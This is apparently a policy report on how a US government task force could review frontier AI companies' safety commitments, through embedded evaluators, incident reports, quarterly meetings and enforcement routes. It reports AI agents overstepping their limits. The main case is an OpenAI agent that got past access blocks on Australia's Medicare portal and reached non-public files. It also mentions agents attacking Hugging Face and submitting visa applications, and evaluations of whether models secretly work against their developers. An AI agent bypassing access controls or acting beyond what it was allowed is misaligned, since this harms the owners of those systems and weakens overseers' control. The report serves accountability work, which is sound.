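Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about staffing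 is hard to dispute. The comparison is also weak because a bank examiner works for the regulator, while METR is a private body that Anthropic invited in. Officials who want METR's findings before a meeting will need their own arrangement with METR, or will have to wait for publication.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect this. It will examine training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

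Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Officials who rely on the reports should look for these refusals first, because they show where Apollo heard something it could not report.

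The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of keeping its commitments under the White House accord. If it also intends them to satisfy its promise to hire an external auditor, officials need to decide before the deadline whether they do. The initial assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, the stages where recent incidents began, but leave out capabilities. The pilot also lasts only four months and will end while OpenAI is still training new models.

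### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

An incident report can expose a failure that every planned check missed, but only after someone has discovered the failure and decided to report it. Both steps can take a long time, as the Australian government learned in 2026.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending ran into blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got around them and reached non-public files. The table combines Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's dates, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, with the government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

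| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
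| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |

(In Australian time the access took place early on June 19, which would make the wait for the email 83 days.)

The 84 days include two delays. For up to 55 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It discovered the breach only through a review of past agent activity, begun after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (Information Age). OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling the government. The company says it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

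A rule that companies must report within, say, three days of discovery would have removed most of the delay between discovery and reporting, but it would not have shortened the delay before discovery. An entry for incidents should therefore record when the event happened, when the company discovered it and when it told the government. If the gap between event and discovery stays long, the company has a monitoring problem, even if it reports incidents promptly once it discovers them.

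The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Ministers described the damage as minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had opened patient records. In a more serious breach, the lack of a named contact on each side could have caused serious harm.

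Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Bot Mutiny, a small blog, takes this from the Guardian. Altman may not have known about the breach himself, which is a good reason to ask a company for a written list of incidents before a meeting instead of relying on its chief executive to raise them.

American officials were similarly surprised by the 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted between May and August 2026. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider making incident reports mandatory. A legal duty would make it harder for companies to delay a report until they had a complete account, but they still could not report incidents they had failed to notice.

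### Employees who report concerns

Employees may know about a problem, such as a skipped test or a warning that a manager ignored, months before it reaches an auditor or an incident report. They can also be wrong, see only part of the company, or have a grievance. Officials should therefore treat employees' accounts as leads and ask the company for the test records or messages that would confirm them.

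Employees who provide evidence bear the risk of doing so. Within weeks of the September pledges, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

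Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right about the dismissals. Either way, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may well say less, even to an evaluator embedded in the company. An official can ask each company for its written rule on what staff may share with evaluators and with the government. It would also help to give employees a contact at the task force who does not attend the meetings with their employer and can follow up a tip without revealing its source.

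## Deciding how often to meet, who attends and what is recorded

Officials then have to present the evidence to people who can act on it. A chief executive can agree on the spot to widen an auditor's contract, whereas a head of government affairs has to seek approval first. A scheduled meeting with a senior official also affects the company beforehand, because someone has to tell the chief executive why an item is late. A safety team that has waited months for two more engineers may get them in the week before the meeting.

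Senior people, however, rarely know the technical detail. Clayton, for example, is a longtime Wall Street lawyer with no background in the tech industry (AFP, *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). He can ask why a contract is late without that background, but he would struggle to tell from a chart whether a company's monitoring covers every model it runs.

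They are also short of time. Hindustan Times, summarising press reports, says the task force is to examine AI risks in finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. Trump has also told it to deal with consumer groups and religious organisations. The reviews can come under political pressure too. AFP reports that Jensen Huang, who heads one of the companies under review, still advises the president on AI, so he can complain directly to the president, Clayton's boss.

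Technical staff from the government and the developer should settle the facts before the senior meeting. About two weeks ahead, they can go through the evidence, mark each claim as agreed or disputed, and write down what test or document would resolve each dispute. The government's staff could come from CAISI, which already tests several frontier developers' models. Without this step, the senior attendees argue about logs that none of them has read, and they tend to accept the most confident speaker's account.

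### Tony Blair's stocktakes

The best-known routine of this kind comes from Britain. Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in 2001, at the start of his second term, to make sure that ministries kept specific promises on health, schools, crime and transport. Michael Barber ran it until 2005 with about 40 staff, and he describes its methods in his memoir *Instruction to Deliver* (2007). Its central event was the stocktake, a meeting at which Blair went through one department's progress:

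1. The department wrote a plan for each target. The plan included a trajectory, a line on a chart showing where the figure should stand at each date if the plan was working.
2. Between meetings, the unit's staff collected the latest figures and compared them with the line.
3. Before the stocktake, the unit and the department went over the figures together, so that the meeting would not become a dispute about whose numbers were right.
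4. Every two or three months, Blair met the minister and the department's senior officials. Barber opened with a few charts, and the discussion concentrated on targets that had fallen behind.
5. Afterwards, officials wrote down the agreed actions and the unit chased them.

Twice a year the unit also rated each priority on a four-colour scale for how likely the department was to deliver it. When progress on a target stalled, a small joint team spent several weeks finding out why, partly by visiting the places that provided the service.

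The trajectory is the part most worth copying. For example, a company might plan to raise the share of planted forbidden actions that its monitoring catches from 40 per cent in April to 90 per cent in October. Steady progress would bring the share to 65 per cent in July. If the monitoring catches only 45 per cent in July's tests, officials know three months before the deadline that the company is likely to miss its target.

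*Public Service Agreements and the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit* (Panchamia and Thomas, 2014), a study for the British think tank the Institute for Government, linked much of the unit's influence to the time Blair personally gave it. Under Gordon Brown, the unit took on a much wider set of targets and lost some of its influence, and the next government closed it in 2010. Many of the services it followed improved, but public spending rose steeply in the same years, so it is hard to say how much the meetings contributed.

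Close attention to a figure also tempts people to adjust it. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined English health targets, including one for ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some ambulance services recorded suspiciously many response times just under eight minutes. A frontier developer whose chief executive faces the same chart every quarter would be similarly tempted, which is a reason for someone outside the company to repeat some of the tests.

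### Quarterly reviews in American agencies

The United States has written a similar routine into law. Under the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which updated the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, large federal agencies choose a few priority goals every two years and name a "goal leader" to answer for each. At least once a quarter, the agency's head and its chief operating officer (usually the deputy head) have to do the following:

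1. Review the last quarter's progress with the goal leader, along with the longer trend and the likelihood of reaching the target.
2. Bring in people inside and outside the agency whose work the goal depends on, and assess whether their programmes are contributing as planned.
3. Sort the goals by their risk of failure.
4. Decide how to improve the prospects of the goals at greatest risk, including any changes to programmes or rules.

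The agencies publish quarterly updates on a government website. The third step is useful when time is short, because the senior people then deal with the worst problems first.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has examined these reviews several times. *Data-Driven Performance Reviews Show Promise But Agencies Should Explore How to Involve Other Relevant Agencies* (2013) found that agencies often left out other bodies whose work affected their goals. In 2015, agencies told the GAO that the reviews had improved their performance, although some still fell short of the required practices. Another 2015 GAO report found that selected agencies did not adequately explain to the public how they checked the quality of their figures.

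The agencies themselves reported the improvements, so their reports are only modest evidence. Moynihan and Kroll (2016), in *Performance Management Routines That Work?*, instead used a GAO survey of federal managers and found that those with more exposure to the quarterly reviews also reported using performance data more in their decisions. There was no comparable link under the earlier law, which relied mainly on written plans and annual reports. The finding is still a correlation based on managers' own answers, and managers can use performance data without their programmes improving.

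Both routines reviewed public bodies. The task force can copy the routines' preparation and follow-up, but it lacks the authority that made departments take these seriously. Blair could instruct or replace a minister, and an agency head can reassign a goal leader. Clayton cannot instruct or replace Mark Zuckerberg, and a company that finds the accord's meetings unpleasant can refuse the request or stop coming.

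### How long a problem waits

If meetings take place at equal intervals and a problem arises at a random moment, it waits on average half an interval for the next meeting. Under a 90-day cycle that is 45 days. Any delay before the company reports the problem comes on top:

average delay = reporting delay + (interval ÷ 2)

| Days between meetings | Meetings a year | Average wait | Average delay if reporting takes 30 days | Longest delay if reporting takes 30 days |
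|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 15 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| 90 | 4 | 45 days | 75 days | 120 days |
| 180 | 2 | 90 days | 120 days | 210 days |

If incidents took as long to report as the Medicare breach, which took 84 days, the average delay before senior review under a quarterly cycle would be 129 days. If technical staff stop accepting evidence for the meeting papers two weeks beforehand, every delay figure rises by 14 days, so incidents should be exempt from the cut-off.

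Problems wait longer for review, on average, when meetings are irregular than when the same number are evenly spaced. Suppose the gaps alternate between 30 days and 150 days. The average gap is still 90 days, but a problem is five times as likely to arise in a long gap as in a short one. One problem in six waits an average of 15 days for the next meeting and the other five wait an average of 75, so the overall average is 65 days, compared with 45 if meetings were held every 90 days. If the protocol that Clayton mentioned in October includes a timetable for the companies, publishing the timetable would let everyone plan around it.

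The acceptable delay between a problem arising and officials discussing it depends on how quickly models change. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The median model to lead the index has stayed on top for about 49 days. Under a quarterly cycle with a 30-day reporting delay, officials would discuss a problem an average of 75 days after it arose, by which time another model would usually have taken the lead.

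Officials could bring the average delay down to 49 days by shortening either part of it. If reporting takes 30 days, they need to meet every 38 days, but if it takes three days, meeting every 92 days is enough. Faster reporting therefore shortens the delay about as much as holding more than twice as many meetings, and it takes up far less meeting time.

The comparison with Epoch's index has limits. Customers may keep using a model for another year after it loses the lead. Many entries in a commitment register also concern the company's organisation, which changes much more slowly than its models, so reviewers do not need to check every month whether a board committee exists.

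A quarterly senior meeting is therefore a reasonable minimum, with a monthly check by technical staff in between. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, part of the defence act Congress passed for fiscal year 2026, requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to meet at least once every three months. That committee plans the department's own approach to advanced AI and does not review companies, so the requirement shows only that senior officials can be expected to meet that often.

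### Fixed dates and emergency meetings

A meeting called after an incident can take place within days, while the people involved still remember what happened. But somebody has to notice the incident and report it, and companies can break commitments without causing one. If a company never hires the auditor it promised, for example, the question will come up only at a scheduled meeting. Emergency meetings also tend to focus on the company with the most recent bad publicity, which may not be the one with the weakest controls.

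Officials need both fixed meetings and meetings triggered by incidents, with the triggers agreed in advance. Reasonable triggers would include a model getting into an outside system without permission and a company switching off a safeguard it had promised to keep. Technical staff could hold a call within three days of an incident being reported, and senior people could meet within ten if the call showed that a commitment was in doubt. The fixed meetings should still go ahead, since a company with many incidents could otherwise spend the whole year discussing emergencies.

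The task force complicates this because Michael handles early warnings and a separate working group handles the accord. A breach reported to Michael's staff may be the best available evidence that a company's controls do not work, so someone has to pass it to the accord group and record it under the relevant commitment.

### Meeting the companies together or separately

The task force appears to have met all six companies together on December 3, since Political Wire quotes Semafor describing a single "meeting with representatives for the signatories". A joint meeting made sense for agreeing on common deadlines, but it works less well for checking which companies have kept them.

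| | All companies together | Each company separately |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Poor: nobody wants to describe weak controls to rivals | Better, though the company is still talking to the government |
| Comparison between firms | Immediate, and a late company may feel embarrassed | Possible if officials ask every company the same questions |
| Trade secrets | At risk, so companies keep to generalities | Easier to protect |
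| Competition law | Riskier if talk turns to prices, suppliers or release dates | Lower risk, unless officials pass one firm's plans to another |
| Senior time for hour-long quarterly reviews | 4 hours a year | 24 hours a year for six companies |

Competition law needs particular care because the law firm Crowell & Moring has already warned about it. The Sherman Act bars rivals from agreeing to restrain trade, and an official's presence does not make such an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. If six AI companies agreed at a joint meeting to delay their next models until March, they could also face antitrust liability, however good their reasons.

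Companies generally have much more freedom to tell the government what its policy should be. They can also ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an opinion before cooperating on something that may not be legal. Ferguson, the Commission's chair, helps lead the task force, so officials have an obvious person to ask which kinds of cooperation are allowed. His presence may also make companies more guarded, since his agency can investigate them.

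It is better for officials to check each company's progress separately and hold a short joint session on matters that concern all six, such as the minimum standard for controls. Officials can show each company how it compares with the other five without naming them. With only six companies, though, a detail such as the size of a safety team could identify one of them.

### The Frontier Model Forum as a go-between

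Faisal's claim that the task force now deals with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum is unconfirmed, but such a change would help with some parts of the accord and hinder others.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose stated purposes include identifying best practices, supporting the development of standards and helping organisations to share information. It is well suited to some of the accord's work, such as drafting the common minimum standard that the six companies need, because an association with lawyers and written agendas is a safer place to do this than a series of private calls.

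However, the Forum's members and the accord's signatories are not all the same companies. The Forum's website lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord. Nvidia and SpaceX have, but it is unclear whether they belong to the Forum. In July both joined a different safety group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, but a company can belong to both groups. Officials should therefore confirm that every signatory receives what they send to the Forum.

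The larger problem is responsibility, because the Forum speaks for all its members at once and cannot order any of them to act. If five companies have hired auditors and one has not, the Forum might truthfully report that "members are making good progress" without naming the one that is behind. Officials could send the Forum draft standards and general questions while keeping a named contact at each company for everything in that company's register.

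### A model agenda and record

An hour with one company is enough if the technical staff have done their work. The suggested times below leave most of the hour for things that have gone wrong.

| Minutes | Item | What the chair needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Agreed facts | Confirmation that neither side has corrections |
| 15 | Items still open from last time | A reason for each delay and a new forecast |
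| 15 | Disputed evidence | A decision on what would settle each dispute |
| 10 | Incidents and new models | Any commitment that they put in doubt |
| 10 | Decisions | An owner and a date for each |
| 5 | Publication | Agreement on what to withhold, and why |

Good news is not an agenda item because the agreed facts already cover it. A company that wants to present its latest safety research can send a paper.

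Somebody from the government should write the record, since whoever drafts it decides how to describe a half-promise. The company then gets a few days to correct errors. If the two sides still disagree, the record should carry both versions. An invented record of a meeting with one company on February 4, 2027 might look like this:

| Item | Evidence and dispute | Decision | Owner | Due | Published |
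|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor | Signed contract; it omits models in internal use | Extend the contract to those models | Chief risk officer | March 1 | Verdict ("partly met") and due date |
| Board committee | Company reports a meeting on January 28; officials have seen no minutes | Supply the minutes on accord business | Company secretary | February 12 | Verdict ("not shown") |
| Monitoring | Company says it caught 9 of 10 planted actions; auditor counts 6 | Repeat the ten tests with a CAISI observer | Head of security | March 10 | That a dispute exists; the result after the repeat |

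The monitoring dispute shows why the minutes should record more than decisions. If they said only that the company would "continue to improve monitoring", an official who joined in May could not tell that the two sides had disagreed about three tests out of ten. The next agenda starts from this table, and any item still open on its due date is handled under the procedure for missed commitments.

The last column needs a default, or what to publish will have to be negotiated every quarter. A sensible default is to publish each company's verdicts, due dates and the requests it has refused, and to withhold technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Representative Josh Gottheimer has questioned whether the task force will produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise, according to Hindustan Times. A published table would give him something to check. It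 would also help guard against officials drifting towards the industry's view.

### What US law requires the task force to disclose

American law may not require the task force to publish much. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Such a group needs a charter and a balanced membership, and it generally has to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers. The law exempts groups made up entirely of federal officers and employees, so it would not apply to the task force if Clayton and other federal officials were its only members.

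The two reported outside participants, David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, complicate this. In a similar 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. If Sacks and Rice only attend and speak, the exemption probably still applies.

Whether the Act covers the meetings with companies depends on what officials ask the companies to do. Federal regulations exempt meetings where a group exchanges facts with officials or where people give individual advice. Asking Anthropic whether it has hired an auditor is clearly exempt. Asking all six companies to recommend jointly what Congress should require would look much more like convening an advisory committee, and the task force is preparing a report on such questions. This is another reason to keep progress reviews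 separate from policy discussions. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is an advisory committee, so the Act's rules apply to its study for the task force. Gold reports that one of the study's three areas is "model control and accountability", which overlaps with the accord.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not cover the president's immediate staff, or White House units whose only job is to advise him. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so the government could argue that the task force's own files fall outside the Act. The Presidential Records Act would then require the White House to keep those files, but the public could not request them until five years after the administration ends.

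Copies held by the Federal Trade Commission or the Pentagon are easier to request, because both are agencies. But they can still withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and classified material. Companies will probably mark most of what they submit as confidential.

The task force should keep its own copy of every document that supports a verdict. If officials read a company's report through a system run by the Frontier Model Forum and don't take a copy, the government may have no record for anyone to request or for a later official to consult.

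## Correcting a missed commitment

When a company misses a commitment, officials and the company need to establish the cause, agree on a plan to fix it, and test the fix. Officials close the item if the fix works and move from discussion to stronger measures if it doesn't.

In the invented meeting record above, a company said its monitoring had caught nine of ten planted actions, while its auditor said six. Suppose a repeat of the tests confirms the auditor's count. The company may explain that an engineer forgot to connect a new test environment to the monitoring system. That may be true, but retraining the engineer might not stop another from making the same mistake. If staff keep asking why, they may find that nobody is required to check the monitoring before a new environment opens, which the company can change.

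The company then writes a corrective action plan, which gives the cause of the missed commitment, the steps to repair it, an owner and a date for each step, the test for closing the plan, and the name of whoever will run that test. The plan also has to limit the danger until the repair is finished. Here, the company could keep every unmonitored environment off the internet in the meantime.

Ten more planted actions would be too few for the test, because monitoring that still missed one forbidden action in ten would have a 35 per cent chance of catching them all (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). With 29 planted actions, that chance falls below 5 per cent (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047), so catching all 29 would be fairly good evidence that the monitoring catches more than 90 per cent of forbidden actions. The calculation assumes that the actions are independent, and 29 versions of the same trick would provide little more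 evidence than one. Repairs can also lapse once people stop paying attention, so the auditor should repeat some of the tests, unannounced, about three months later.

### Who decides that a repair is finished

The accord's signatories agreed that companies should have issues "promptly identified and resolved", according to the text quoted by The Western Journal, but they set no time limit. They left each company's internal team and board committee to fix problems, and the text doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree that a problem has been resolved.

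The company's engineers know the system best and should design the repair. But if the company also decides when the missed commitment has been corrected, it can save money and embarrassment by judging its own work generously. Even an honest manager may count a new written procedure as a repair before anyone has followed it.

A better arrangement is for the company to propose closing the item and supply its evidence. The external auditor or CAISI, the government's testing centre, then repeats the test, and the task force records a decision with its reasons. A company that disagrees can add its objection to the record, but the item stays open.

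### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known answer to what officials should do when a company doesn't repair the problem. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators start with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases end. If a company doesn't respond, they move up one step at a time to harsher sanctions, and they move back down once it cooperates.

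Starting with persuasion takes few resources and avoids antagonising companies that would have fixed the problem anyway. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works best when companies know that regulators can escalate to severe sanctions. They also argued that regulators need intermediate steps. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and companies can work this out.

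A small sanction can give a company more reason to act than a much larger one if officials are more likely to impose it. Suppose a repair costs $10 million. If there is only a 0.5 per cent chance that officials will impose a $1 billion sanction, the expected cost of doing nothing is $5 million, and the company saves money by waiting. A $20 million fine with a 60 per cent chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $12 million, which is more than the cost of the repair.

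The table sets the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's example beside the nearest equivalents for a broken commitment under the accord.

| Step | Nearest equivalent under the accord |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Review meetings and a corrective action plan |
| Warning letter | A published verdict of "missed" |
| Civil penalty | None in the accord, though some other laws carry fines |
| Criminal penalty | None for breaking the accord |
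| Suspending or revoking a licence | None, because developers need no general licence to train or sell models |

The accord therefore offers few ways to escalate when a company misses a commitment. As of early October, nothing the government had released gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The deadlines of December 3 had no stated penalty. In its report on that meeting, relayed by Political Wire, Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" but wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to it. So far, the meeting has added only deadlines and the prospect of an uncomfortable conversation about missing them.

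The US government has stronger powers than this, but they belong to other agencies and rest on laws written for other purposes. For the accord to include these stronger responses, someone would have to decide which powers apply to which failures and tell the companies beforehand.

### Publication and the Federal Trade Commission

Publicly reporting a missed commitment is the easiest step because it requires no new law. Its effect depends on who reads the report. Customers choosing between chatbots may never hear that a board committee failed to meet, but investors probably would. Anthropic had filed confidentially for an initial public offering by June 2026, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and people buying a company's shares would probably want an explanation if the government found that it had broken a safety promise.

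Breaking a public promise may also give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a case against a developer. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, it has to show that the company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that the matter was important enough to affect their choices. The commission has used this approach for years against companies that broke their privacy policies.

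The strength of the commission's case depends heavily on how the company worded its commitment. If a company advertises that an independent auditor checks its models when it has no auditor, it has made a false statement about the present, and the case is fairly simple. If it promised in December to hire an auditor and then didn't, it can reply that it meant to, and the commission would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or had no reasonable basis for making it. The promise about the board committee would be harder still to enforce, because the companies said only that they "will aim to" have it meet. The commission would also have to persuade a court that people chose a product partly because of such promises.

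The Federal Trade Commission's penalties come slowly. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not use the legal provision it usually relied on to recover money for consumers in federal court. A first case over a broken safety promise would probably end in an order to stop the deception. Violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order, but that was seven years after the order, long enough for several generations of AI models.

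The commission was already investigating AI companies when they signed the accord. On September 30, 2026, the day after the signing, a commission official confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had been running for weeks, so it cannot have begun as a check on the accord's promises. It could still matter to the task force, whose leaders include the commission's chairman, because the commission can compel companies to hand over documents. No such power has been announced for the task force.

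### Purchasing and export controls: the case of Anthropic

Government departments can refuse to buy from a company, and the Commerce Department can require a licence to export technology. In 2026 the Trump administration used both powers against Anthropic, so that case is a good test of whether officials use them to enforce safety commitments.

The purchasing dispute began early in the year, when Anthropic refused to drop limits on the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, removed Claude from its own systems and barred contractors from using it for department work. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as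 ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, which appears to be a copy of an ABC News report. In a separate case, a federal judge in California had already blocked a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The appeals court's ruling left the other designation in place, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the surviving restrictions as active.

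In this dispute, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the company regarded as a safeguard. Anthropic had not missed a safety commitment. The National Law Review reads the ruling as opening the way for the law to be used against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. Four days after the ruling, Anthropic's chief executive signed the accord alongside the president whose administration had won the case.

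The export controls were closer to a safety measure. Officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The information came from an Amazon researcher through Amazon's chief executive, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatening civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

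A senior official blamed the episode on Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Whichever account is fairer, the government had gone close to the top of the pyramid within days, for a fault that no earlier commitment had defined.

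The terms on which the controls ended are more useful for a review. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the remaining restrictions. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. This is the clearest link in the American record between a safety commitment and a serious sanction. However, the reported terms include no dates and no test of completion, so Anthropic would have trouble predicting what would bring the controls back.

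Export controls are also poorly suited to this purpose. Reddie points out that lawmakers designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas a model can stay on American computers while people abroad use it over the internet. Whether that counts as an export is unsettled. And if officials use the controls because a developer's contract with an auditor is late, they will cut off customers who have nothing to do with the delay.

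The government could use its purchasing power more narrowly by writing conditions into new contracts. A department could require any company selling it a frontier model to have an external auditor with access to the logs, and decline to renew the contract if the auditor left. This would affect companies unevenly, since some sell far more to the government than others. But it would tie the sanction to a safety commitment, and companies would know the condition before signing.

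New legislation would be the most direct way to add the missing steps, and both the accord and the task force's reported charter leave that option open. But the threat of legislation is weak for now. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some executives have asked for it.

### Duties that already have legal force

Some of the companies' duties are already law elsewhere. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information, test a model, order changes and restrict or recall the model. Fines can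 reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. (A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.)

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act defines critical incidents narrowly, so a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal might not qualify. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while the European maximum for a developer with worldwide revenue of $40 billion would be $1.2 billion.

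Under the California law, a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the company writes it in. The task force could ask each signatory to copy the accord's four layers, with their dates, into its California framework. A company can later change the framework, but it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so it could not drop a promise quietly.

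Illinois also has a law on safety audits, which overlaps with the accord's promise of an external auditor. If the law applies to a company that lacks an auditor, officials should refer the matter to the state instead of negotiating. Both states' laws face some political risk because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration that wants companies to keep the accord may therefore also be trying to remove laws that could help enforce it.

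### Boeing after the door-plug failure

The US aviation regulator's recent dealings with Boeing show what a corrective action plan can look like when the government can impose a strong sanction. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, which is a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

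The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. On January 24 it said it would not let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX, which held the company to 38 aircraft a month. On February 28 the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to fix its quality problems.

Boeing's leaders presented the plan to Whitaker on May 30. It covered training, simpler work instructions, defects from suppliers, and the company's safety culture. Six measures would show whether the factory was improving:

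- the share of employees proficient in core skills
- hours spent correcting faulty parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants
- shortages of parts
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory
- quality defects found before delivery

Senior FAA officials would meet Boeing every week to go through the measures and any difficulties, with a further review each month. These meetings are much more frequent than a quarterly review. The measures describe work on the factory floor, where the failure had begun, instead of counting new policies. The FAA also put more inspectors in the factories.

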